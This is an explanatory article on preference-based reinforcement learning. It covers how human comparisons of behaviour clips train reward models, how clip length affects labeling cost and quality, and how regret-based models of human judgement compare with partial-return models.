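# Clip length, clip selection and history-dependent judgement when people compare agent behaviour

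## What does a comparison of two clips tell a reward model?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task by having people compare samples of its behaviour. A person watches two short video clips of, say, a simulated robot, picks the better one, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. One algorithm uses these choices to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the robot does, and another trains the robot to collect as much reward as it can. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it. Its results depend on how long the clips are, which clips people compare, and how people judge them. People may not judge a clip by adding up its rewards, as the usual mathematics assumes.

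When a robot has to walk across a room to a charging dock, its state is its situation at one moment, meaning its position, heading and joint angles. An action is what it does next, such as a stride or a turn. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a clip (often called a "segment" in papers) is a contiguous run of steps cut from one trajectory. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which has five parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

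An engineer usually writes the reward function. For the dock, it could give −1 for every step until arrival, so that the shortest walk earns the highest total. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. People can't always demonstrate the behaviour either. Zhang and colleagues compare a person in this position to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful feedback.

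### The comparison loop

Most later work builds on a design that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the currently predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
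3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the answers collected so far, and its predictions become the reward for the policy.

In each query, a labeler compared two clips, each one to two seconds long. The paid contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. In the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 answers per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, although no reward function was available for that behaviour.

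Researchers deliberately keep collecting comparisons of new clips from the policy that the reward model is training. As the policy improves, it reaches states that the early clips never showed, where a reward model fitted only to those clips is unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

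### From a choice to a number

Suppose that in clip A the robot takes four strides towards the dock, and that in clip B it takes two and then stands still. The person picks A. To learn from this, the reward model needs a rule connecting its per-step numbers to the person's choice, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players:

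$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers A to B. The symbols $s_t^A$ and $a_t^A$ stand for the state and action at step $t$ of clip A, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's output for that step, with the hat as a reminder that it is an estimate. The sum over all steps of a clip is the clip's partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write the same rule more compactly, as a logistic function of the difference between the two partial returns:

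$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R_A - R_B)\right)}$$

If the model gives each stride 0.5 and each step of standing still 0, then $R_A = 2$ and $R_B = 1$, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. Partial returns of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training then makes the predictions fit the answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all queries:

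$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. The loss leaves out queries answered "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so answers to which the model gave a low probability change the model most. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

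*VaDar* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry over summed per-state rewards as the most popular data-driven way to get a dense reward, one that gives a signal at every step and not just at the end.

### Four assumptions inside the sum

The formula is also a theory of the labeler, and it takes four things for granted.

- The reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. A reward of this kind is Markovian, and one that also depends on earlier steps is non-Markovian. A labeler who marks the robot down for crossing the same patch of floor a second time breaks the assumption, because the state and action can be identical on both passes.
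- Steps add up. A labeler who rejects any clip with a fall in it, and who thinks two falls no worse than one, is not adding.
- Every step counts equally. A labeler who mostly remembers the last half-second gives the end of the clip more weight than the beginning.
- Nothing outside the clip matters. A labeler who prefers the clip that ends with a clear path to the dock is judging what will happen after it stops.

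In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) identify two flaws in most earlier work, which assumes that the reward is Markovian and gives every step of a clip equal weight. People see a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they rate a later one, and they are sensitive to remarkable moments. Whether these effects are large enough to matter is an empirical question. Whether a reward counts as Markovian also depends partly on what the state records. If the state includes a record of the floor already covered, a penalty for going in circles becomes Markovian. Christiano and colleagues included a little history in their Atari experiments by giving the reward model the last four frames instead of one, and they noted that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence.

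If the reward may depend on history, assuming that step rewards add up does not restrict how clips can be scored. For any clip score $U$, however holistic, we can define the reward at step $t$ as the score of the clip up to $t$ minus its score up to $t-1$. The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to $U$ minus the score of an empty clip, which is the same for every clip. Additivity is therefore restrictive only when combined with the Markovian assumption.

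Experimenters can also push labelers towards the formula by telling them to ignore what happens outside the clip, as the formula assumes they do. The contractors' instructions in 2017 read "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and for Atari they added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation. Other instructions conflicted with the formula. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they told contractors to prefer the clip with more movement to the right and, if the two were "roughly tied", the one in which the robot's centre was higher. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 10 centimetres, and the robot moves 0 centimetres with its centre high in clip A, 6 centimetres with its centre at middling height in clip B, and 12 centimetres with its centre low in clip C. The rule then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No system that gives each clip a single score,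 additive or not, can reproduce this cycle. In practice such triples may be rare enough for the noise in the model to absorb them, and Hopper did learn to hop.

### One label, many rewards

A person who picks clip A does not say which stride was good. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a clip account for its label, and the label alone is not enough to solve it because different step rewards can have the same sum. The four steps of clip A had rewards of 0.5 each, which add up to 2, but so do rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0, or 0, 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −3, 5 and −5. Against a clip B worth 1, each of these sets gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, even though they would reward a robot for quite different behaviour.

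Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that when labels are few, the choice among reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary, and the learner can get the total reward for each clip right but distribute it wrongly within the clip. Such a reward function is inaccurate on behaviour outside the labeled set.

The gradient of the loss hints at which solution training tends towards, because the derivative with respect to the reward is the same for every step in the chosen clip, $-(1-P)$. In the example that is −0.27 for all four strides. The label therefore raises the reward of every step in the chosen clip equally and lowers that of every step in the other clip equally, so any finer distinction has to come from other labels or from how the network generalises. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement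 Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted what a standard per-step reward model had learned on a simulated task of closing a box. The predicted rewards were almost flat within each clip, while the true reward rose and fell. They explain that the loss stops separating the two clips once the chosen clip's total is ahead. This slightly overstates the effect, since the gradient only shrinks in size, from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.27 at a lead of 1 and about 0.02 at a lead of 4. With 100 labels, the policy trained with this kind of reward model closed the box in 1.6% of attempts. The same method succeeded in 98% of attempts at pulling a lever, so any harm from poor credit assignment depends heavily on the task.

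More labels help separate the rewards of individual steps, because the same step appears alongside different steps in different clips. If two clips differ only in their last step, the comparison tests only that step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of all possible clips fully determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided the labeler's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the labeler compares only whole trajectories, the labels leave some ambiguity about whether reward comes earlier or later in the trajectory, but this particular ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best.

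A labeler's errors are useful because how often they pick the worse clip shows how much worse it is. If they never erred, their choices would show only the ranking. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and no real dataset contains many comparisons of every pair of clips.

It also relies on comparing clips of different lengths, which experiments seldom do. When clips have equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both partial returns by the same amount. The difference between them and the predicted choices stay the same, so no number of labels can determine the constant. Knox and colleagues show how harmful this ambiguity can be in tasks that end on success. If the walking robot's reward changes from −1 per step to +1, the comparisons fit equally well, but the best policy is now to stay away from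 the dock for as long as possible. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks, though the reason they gave was that the timing of an ending would leak information about the goal.

### Scripted teachers

Most experiments on these questions replace people with a scripted teacher, a program that sums a known task reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on such programs, gives two reasons for using them. Human answers are too slow to collect for every test of an algorithm. Researchers also can't observe the reward a person has in mind, so they can't score the trained policy against it, as they can with a script's known reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) still draws its benchmark labels from a reward hidden from the learner.

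In the 2017 robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, though each task had only one human-labeled run. The exception was teaching a four-legged robot to walk, where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

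Lee and colleagues also wrote variants of their scripted teacher, each with one defect. One variant flips 10% of its labels, another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and others declare ties when the clips' total rewards are close or skip pairs in which neither clip earns much. A "myopic" variant multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip, so the first step of a 25-step clip counts 8% as much as the last. The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often performed poorly with the label-flipping and random-choice teachers. *RIME* (2024), a study of learning from noisy labels, uses the same family of scripted teachers.

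The myopic script breaks the assumption that all steps are weighted equally. The other three assumptions still hold by construction, because every variant computes its answers from per-step task rewards inside the clip. Experiments with these scripts can show whether an algorithm recovers a per-step reward from comparisons, but not whether people judge clips that way. Knox and colleagues found that regret, the shortfall from optimal behaviour, predicts human choices between short clips better than partial return does. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used a script that compared the summed rewards of whole trajectories instead, which makes credit assignment harder.

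## How does clip length change the quality of the labels?

With human labelers, clip length affects how long each answer takes and may also affect how reliable it is. A person first has to work out what the robot is doing, and may get bored or miss something along the way. A scripted teacher, by contrast, adds up the rewards of fifty steps as reliably as those of five.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped the reward model significantly more per comparison but significantly less per frame. Labelers needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips their answer time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which answer time was already linear, which were 1.5 seconds for most of the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. The best-known advice on clip length thus rests on one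 team's reported experience, which they describe in a few sentences without giving answer times or error rates for different lengths.

Christiano and colleagues tested the extreme case on the robotics tasks, replacing clips with single steps and keeping the number of labels at 700. Performance changed a great deal, and they judged that matching the earlier results would take significantly more comparisons. A script supplied these labels, and a lack of context doesn't make a script's labels less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a comparison of single steps gives the reward model less information, but it does not show whether people judge single frames badly. For human labellers, the paper reports only that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that in Atari longer clips were often easier to compare because they give more context.

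Some of that context came from outside the clips. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before labeling, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. They were also instructed to treat a clip as average play if it began after the player had died.

This preparation may not have been enough for Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks while avoiding enemies and the edge. The policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, although one trained on scripted labels for clips of the same length eventually came close to a policy trained on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and hard to evaluate. That would explain why only the human labels failed. However, they also mention inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labeling for Atari in general,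 and these might also explain the failure. There was only one human-labeled run.

In other conditions, people can judge Qbert well enough to train a policy. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 comparisons per Atari game from crowd workers in *Uni-RLHF*. A Qbert policy trained on these labels scored about 11,300, compared with about 8,200 for scripted labels and 11,000 for the game's own reward. But the policy learned from a fixed set of recorded games, so it did not have to discover good play by itself. The result therefore doesn't rule out confusion in the earlier experiment.

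Before 2017, Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, so we can't conclude from these figures that an algorithm learns more from an hour of human time spent on short clips than from an hour spent on whole trajectories.

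### What an hour of labeling buys

Suppose that each comparison takes a fixed time $c$ for the labeler to get their bearings, plus $k$ seconds for every second of clip length $L$:

$$t = c + kL$$

The table below uses illustrative values of $c = 2.5$ seconds and $k = 1$. With these values, comparing two 1.5-second clips takes 4 seconds, the middle of the three to five seconds that the 2017 contractors took. The two clips play side by side, so an hour of labeling can cover up to two hours of footage. The last column gives the break-even value of a label, which is how useful it must be, relative to a label on 1.5-second clips, for an hour of labeling to be equally useful.

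| Clip length | Time per label | Labels per hour | Footage judged per hour | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 2.5 s | 1,440 | almost none | 0.63 |
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 20 min | 0.75 |
| 1.5 s | 4 s | 900 | 45 min | 1 |
| 3.5 s | 6 s | 600 | 70 min | 1.5 |
| 7.5 s | 10 s | 360 | 90 min | 2.5 |
| 17.5 s | 20 s | 180 | 105 min | 5 |

Shortening clips from 1.5 seconds to half a second discards two thirds of each clip but yields only a third more labels, because the labeler still has to work out what is happening in each one. Lengthening clips from 7.5 to 17.5 seconds halves the number of labels and adds only 15 minutes of footage in total.

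The best length depends on how quickly a label gains value as clips get longer. Suppose that its value is proportional to $L^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Longer clips are then more helpful per clip and less helpful per frame, as Christiano and colleagues observed. The value gained per hour is proportional to $L^\alpha/(c+kL)$, which is greatest at

$$L^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c}{k}$$

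With the illustrative figures, the best length is 0.8 seconds if $\alpha$ is 0.25, 2.5 seconds if it is 0.5, and 7.5 seconds if it is 0.75. The two qualitative findings are therefore compatible with a best length anywhere from under a second to many seconds. Taking the shortest clip in the linear range avoids the waste at the short end, but this rule is based on time alone and not on $\alpha$. The formula also suggests using longer clips for scenes that take longer to understand, since $L^*$ grows with $c$.

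In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Each label therefore took about 3.6 seconds and cost about 0.7 cents. In the illustrative model, the same number of labels on 7.5-second clips would take almost 14 hours and cost about $100.

Two studies of other kinds of video labeling give some support to the two parts of the model. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, annotators marked when events happened. A minute-long clip took them five to six times as long as a ten-second one. If labeling time were strictly proportional to clip length, the ratio would be six. A ratio of five would imply a fixed time per clip equal to the time needed to label 2.5 seconds of video. The task took much more work than choosing between two clips,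 because annotators replayed each candidate event at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. A single pass took about 24 times the running time of the video, and nearly half of the labeling time went on the 14% of clips longer than forty seconds.

*PREFAB* (2026), a study in which people annotated their own emotions, illustrates the fixed time and effort that each clip requires. It set a minimum clip length of five seconds, partly because people usually take one to three seconds, and occasionally up to six, to label a feeling after perceiving it. More than half of the clips were still under six seconds, and having so many short clips probably made participants more tired when they had no preview of the surrounding material. Previews lowered the workload but took time to watch. Once the clips added up to more than about half of the original recording, annotating them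 with previews could take longer than annotating the whole recording. A short clip with a preview may therefore take as much time as a longer clip.

### Clip lengths in use

Labelers watch a clip for a number of seconds, but a reward model processes it as a series of steps, and the number of steps per second varies between tasks. In the 2017 robotics experiments, 1.5-second clips contained between 15 and 60 steps. In a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square, three steps can be a complete manoeuvre that is easy to understand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used three-step clips to study whether researchers can get people to judge clips in the way a preference model assumes.

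In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves labeled clips of simulated robots running and walking. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) showed people full episodes of a simulated robot arm picking up a can and placing it in a bin.

| Study | Task | Steps | Seconds | Labelers | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 15–60 | 1.5 | Mostly contractors, the authors for some tasks | Shortest length with linear answer time |
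| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 25 | 1.7 | Mostly contractors | Same rule |
| Mu and colleagues | Simulated running and walking | 50 | 1.5 | The authors | Matches the 50 steps of PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm |
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | Grid world | 3, or fewer if the episode ends | – | Study participants, 35–50 pairs each | Follows Knox and colleagues |
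| Lyu and colleagues | Placing cans in bins | Up to about 160 | Up to 8 | 42 study participants | Complete episodes |

Only Christiano and colleagues based clip length on how people behave while labeling. In the can task, the eight-second limit came from the data, because Lyu and colleagues dropped human demonstrations longer than the longest machine-generated episode.

In one experiment in the grid world, 72 of the 500 pairs chosen for labeling combined a three-action clip with a shorter one that reached the end of the episode. The experiment included such pairs because Knox and colleagues had found them essential for learning a reward from partial returns in that setting.

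### Agreement, consistency and fatigue

A limited literature search found no study in which people labeled the same behaviour at several clip lengths while everything else stayed fixed. Knox and colleagues varied only the length, from 1 to 20 steps, but they used synthetic labels, so their experiment measures what a learner can do with clips of each length and leaves out human error.

Comparing error rates across studies can't show how clip length affects label quality, because other features of labeling have large effects. Yuan and colleagues labeled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left and used their answers as a standard for crowd workers. Some workers received only a description of the task, and others also saw five worked examples. In the last condition, the researchers also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert answers. Agreement with the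 experts rose at each stage and reached 98%. Some of the filter's effect is automatic, because it removes the labels that disagree most, but the worked examples also helped, and neither changed the clip length.

Accuracy also depends on how close the two clips are in quality. Mu and colleagues compared their own labels with the known task reward, using 60 queries at each size of reward difference, and their accuracy fell as the difference shrank. Differences in total reward have more time to build up in longer clips, so agreement with the task reward could rise with length even if people understood the longer clips no better.

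Lyu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people judge complete episodes. In a preliminary study, twelve people each labeled 36 pairs, then explained their choices while watching recordings of their screens. Labeling took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. All of them gave safety or efficiency as their top priority, and their idea of efficiency included total time and path length, which a viewer can't see in a 1.5-second clip from the middle of a reach.

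Although participants saw the whole episode, one missed a small collision between a can and the table. Another at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because the robot might not be able to pick it up again, but changed his priorities after watching the robot pick it up. Three became bored and mentally exhausted, and one of them called the work "incredibly tedious".

The researchers then built an interface, FARPLS, that helps people find the important moments without shortening the clip. Buttons replay collisions or the moment the arm picks up the can, and charts show how unusual an episode's features are within the dataset. The interface presents pairs with clearly different features early on. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then displays praise if the labeler gives the same answer or a suggestion to rest if the answer has changed.

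They tested it with 42 new participants, half of whom used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labeled 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in own labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
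| Feeling of having missed details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

People with the plain interface gave less consistent answers but weren't significantly less confident in them. Both groups were neutral on whether they had missed details, as one would expect if people can't tell what they missed.

The times work out at 11.7 seconds per pair with the plain interface and 16.3 with FARPLS. To weigh FARPLS's slower pace against its better consistency, suppose each person has a fixed preference for every pair, with no ties, and answers against it with probability $e$ each time. A person's two answers to the same pair then match with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. The plain interface's match rate of 79% corresponds to an error rate of about 12%, and FARPLS's 89% to about 6%. In an hour, the plain interface would yield about 307 labels with 37 errors, and FARPLS about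 221 labels with 13 errors. Which batch is better depends on how well the learning algorithm copes with wrong labels.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the replay buttons and charts from that of FARPLS's other features. Only the FARPLS group received messages about their consistency, which may have made them more careful or encouraged them to remember earlier answers. Because FARPLS presents clearly different pairs first, its early repeats may also have been easier to judge. Comparing repeated answers also doesn't reveal mistakes that labelers share or repeat, since a labeler who overlooks the same collision twice can still be consistent.

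Fatigue doesn't depend only on the number of comparisons. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people with the plain interface labeled 115 pairs in an average of 22.5 minutes, and both groups got faster per pair as they went on. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched recorded robot videos and became severely fatigued after completing about 41 comparisons in the 30 minutes allowed, or one every 44 seconds or so. The participants, videos and tasks all differed, so clip length may have had little to do with the difference between the studies.

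Average speed can also hide a decline in attention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked how often three people labeling the sentiment of texts gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the three annotators, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Clip comparisons could easily include a similar check. If the interface randomly assigns clips to the left or right, long runs of "left" would be a warning sign. The check could also show whether an hour of many short clips tires people more than an hour of fewer long ones.

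### Vision-language models as labelers

Some researchers now replace the human labeler with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. This removes the problem of labeler fatigue. Many of these systems give the model still images instead of video, so researchers often have to decide how many images should represent a clip.

A common method shows the model only the last image, which hides how the robot got there. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) drew the path of the robot's gripper on that image, in a line that darkened from bright yellow at the start to show direction. GPT-4o then compared two such images. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the drawings improved labeling accuracy by roughly 15–20%. They gave the model information about the whole trajectory without adding images, so the number of images is only a rough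 measure of how much of the behaviour a labeler sees.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead uses the first, middle and last image of each clip. It argues that a single image doesn't represent the behaviour in enough detail, and it settled on three after preliminary experiments. Three images can still miss a brief collision that happens between them, whatever the clip's length.

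The content of the two clips also affects label accuracy. *PRIMT* (2025) compared automatic labels with human experts' labels. Vision-language models were generally more accurate when the clips looked more different, and language models, which worked from text descriptions, were more accurate when the differences over time were clearer. A longer clip may therefore help one kind of model and not the other, depending on what the extra seconds contain.

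Single images can be enough for some tasks, such as opening a drawer, where progress is visible in a still frame, though they can't show how fast a robot is running. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five individual frames at a time by how far the robot had got with its task. Their best configuration reached a mean final success rate of 86%, and on opening a drawer it matched a policy trained on the true reward.

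## How do the moments before and after a clip affect the choice?

A labeler can often guess what happens after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is still racing towards the wall when the clip ends. In the other, the car starts out heading for a crash but ends up with only a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within either clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably still prefer the clip with the scrape.

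A formula for such a preference needs a number for how good a situation is. The value of a state, written $V(s)$, is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends on how the agent acts, and $V^*(s)$ is the value if the agent acts optimally.

### Three accounts of the choice

All three accounts below use the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model and differ only in the score each clip gets. The standard account uses the partial return $R$ and leaves out everything before and after the clip.

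Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, which measures how much reward the agent threw away during the clip. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_L$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(R + V^*(s_L)\right)$$

The first term is the best total available when the clip starts. The bracket holds the reward the agent collected plus the best total still available when the clip ends. An agent that makes no mistakes has a regret of 0, and each mistake adds to it. Labelers should tend to choose the clip with less regret:

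$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)\right)}$$

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, which presents an algorithm for training policies directly from clip comparisons, replace the best possible future with the labeler's own forecast. Their score for a clip of $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L, a_L)$$

The sum adds up the rewards of every step but the last, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\hat Q$ is the labeler's estimate of the reward from the last step onwards if the robot carries on with its current policy, and it may be wrong by a limited amount. The starting state has no term of its own. (Assmus and colleagues also print the regret model, but with the sign reversed, which would make the worse clip the likelier choice. The version above follows Knox and colleagues.)

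Suppose the walking robot is five steps from its dock and every step gives a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the dock, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard account gives A a probability of 0.5. The best possible total from $d$ steps away is $-d$, so the regret of A is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the regret of B is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The regret model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98.

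The forecast gives the same answer as regret if the labeler ignores discounting and expects the robot to walk straight to the dock after either clip. But the two can disagree when the clips start in different places. The table shows the probability of choosing A under each account.

| Distance from dock in clip A | Distance from dock in clip B | Partial return | Regret | Reward plus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
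| 5 to 3 | 5 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 7 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 12 to 10 | 3 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the last row, one robot walks the right way but is far from the dock, while the other walks the wrong way but is fairly close. The first ranks higher under regret because it made good decisions, but the second ranks higher under the forecast because it is closer to the dock.

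Labelers can also disagree because they imagine different futures. Suppose a clip ends three steps from the dock, in front of a narrow gap that the robot's current policy usually takes 30 steps to get through. A robot that moved perfectly would get through quickly, so the clip has little regret. But a labeler who has watched this robot struggle with the gap would expect a long delay, and might prefer a clip that ends seven steps from the dock on open floor.

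Luck adds another complication. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, even if buying the ticket was a poor decision. To judge the decision and not the outcome, Knox and colleagues use a more general formula for tasks with random results:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally. The difference $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the action's advantage. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, so regret is minus the sum of the advantages.

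### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested these accounts on people whose reward they knew because they had taught it to them. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move usually costs a dollar, or two on brick. A coin adds a dollar and a roadblock takes one away. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. After some practice rounds, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

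The researchers collected answers from 143 people but kept only 50 participants, who gave 1,812 usable answers. They removed 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one.

They then measured how well each account predicted answers held out from fitting, using cross-entropy loss. They also fitted a more flexible model that gave the start value, partial return and end value separate free weights.

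| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value with free weights | 0.548 |

None of these losses is close to zero, partly because people could answer "same", and each such answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss whatever the model predicts. The flexible model is a better benchmark than zero, and its loss is 0.145 lower than that of a coin flip. The regret model achieves about 83% of that improvement and the partial return model about half. Adding a fixed chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

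People also responded to the start and end states when the difference in partial return stayed the same. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 or exactly 2. In both groups, people were more likely to choose a clip if its state had improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The flexible model's weights show which parts of regret people used. Relative to a weight of 1 on partial return, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. These weights would be 1 and −1 if people judged by regret, and 1 and 0 if they judged by a forecast of optimal behaviour. People therefore weighted the end value almost exactly as both accounts predict, but their weight on the start value was about halfway between the two predictions. With the fitted weights, the probabilities of choosing clip A in the three pairs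 of robot clips above are about 0.78, 0.67 and 0.5. These labelers would have been about evenly split between the good walker far from the dock and the bad walker close to it.

The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it doesn't show how much this matters in ordinary datasets. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret predict different choices. They also kept only people who understood the rules well, who are more likely to recognise good play, as the regret model requires. But they designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out, which should have made the regret model fit people's choices less well.

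Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions, and found the best policy for each. When they split the answers into sets of about 18 to 91, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model nearly always had a slightly higher average return. The partial return model reached near-optimal driving only because the researchers had added a second batch of pairs to help it, including the clips that end the game early. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

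They tried a score without the start value too, which is close to the forecast account. Regret matched or beat it at learning rewards.

### Mistaking regret for reward

Most systems still fit partial returns, however people actually judge. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a system learns if its labelers judge by regret. The standard model fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the choices. When choices follow regret, the numbers that fit are the advantages. In the docking task, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the system would learn 0 for a step towards the dock, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away.

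If the system learns the advantages exactly, this mistake does not harm the choice of policy. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and all the others are negative, so an agent that maximises total reward always chooses the best action. Training may even be easier, because each step's reward immediately shows whether the action was right. This could explain why fitting partial returns has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, also point out that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned from people in 2017 seemed to reflect future reward.

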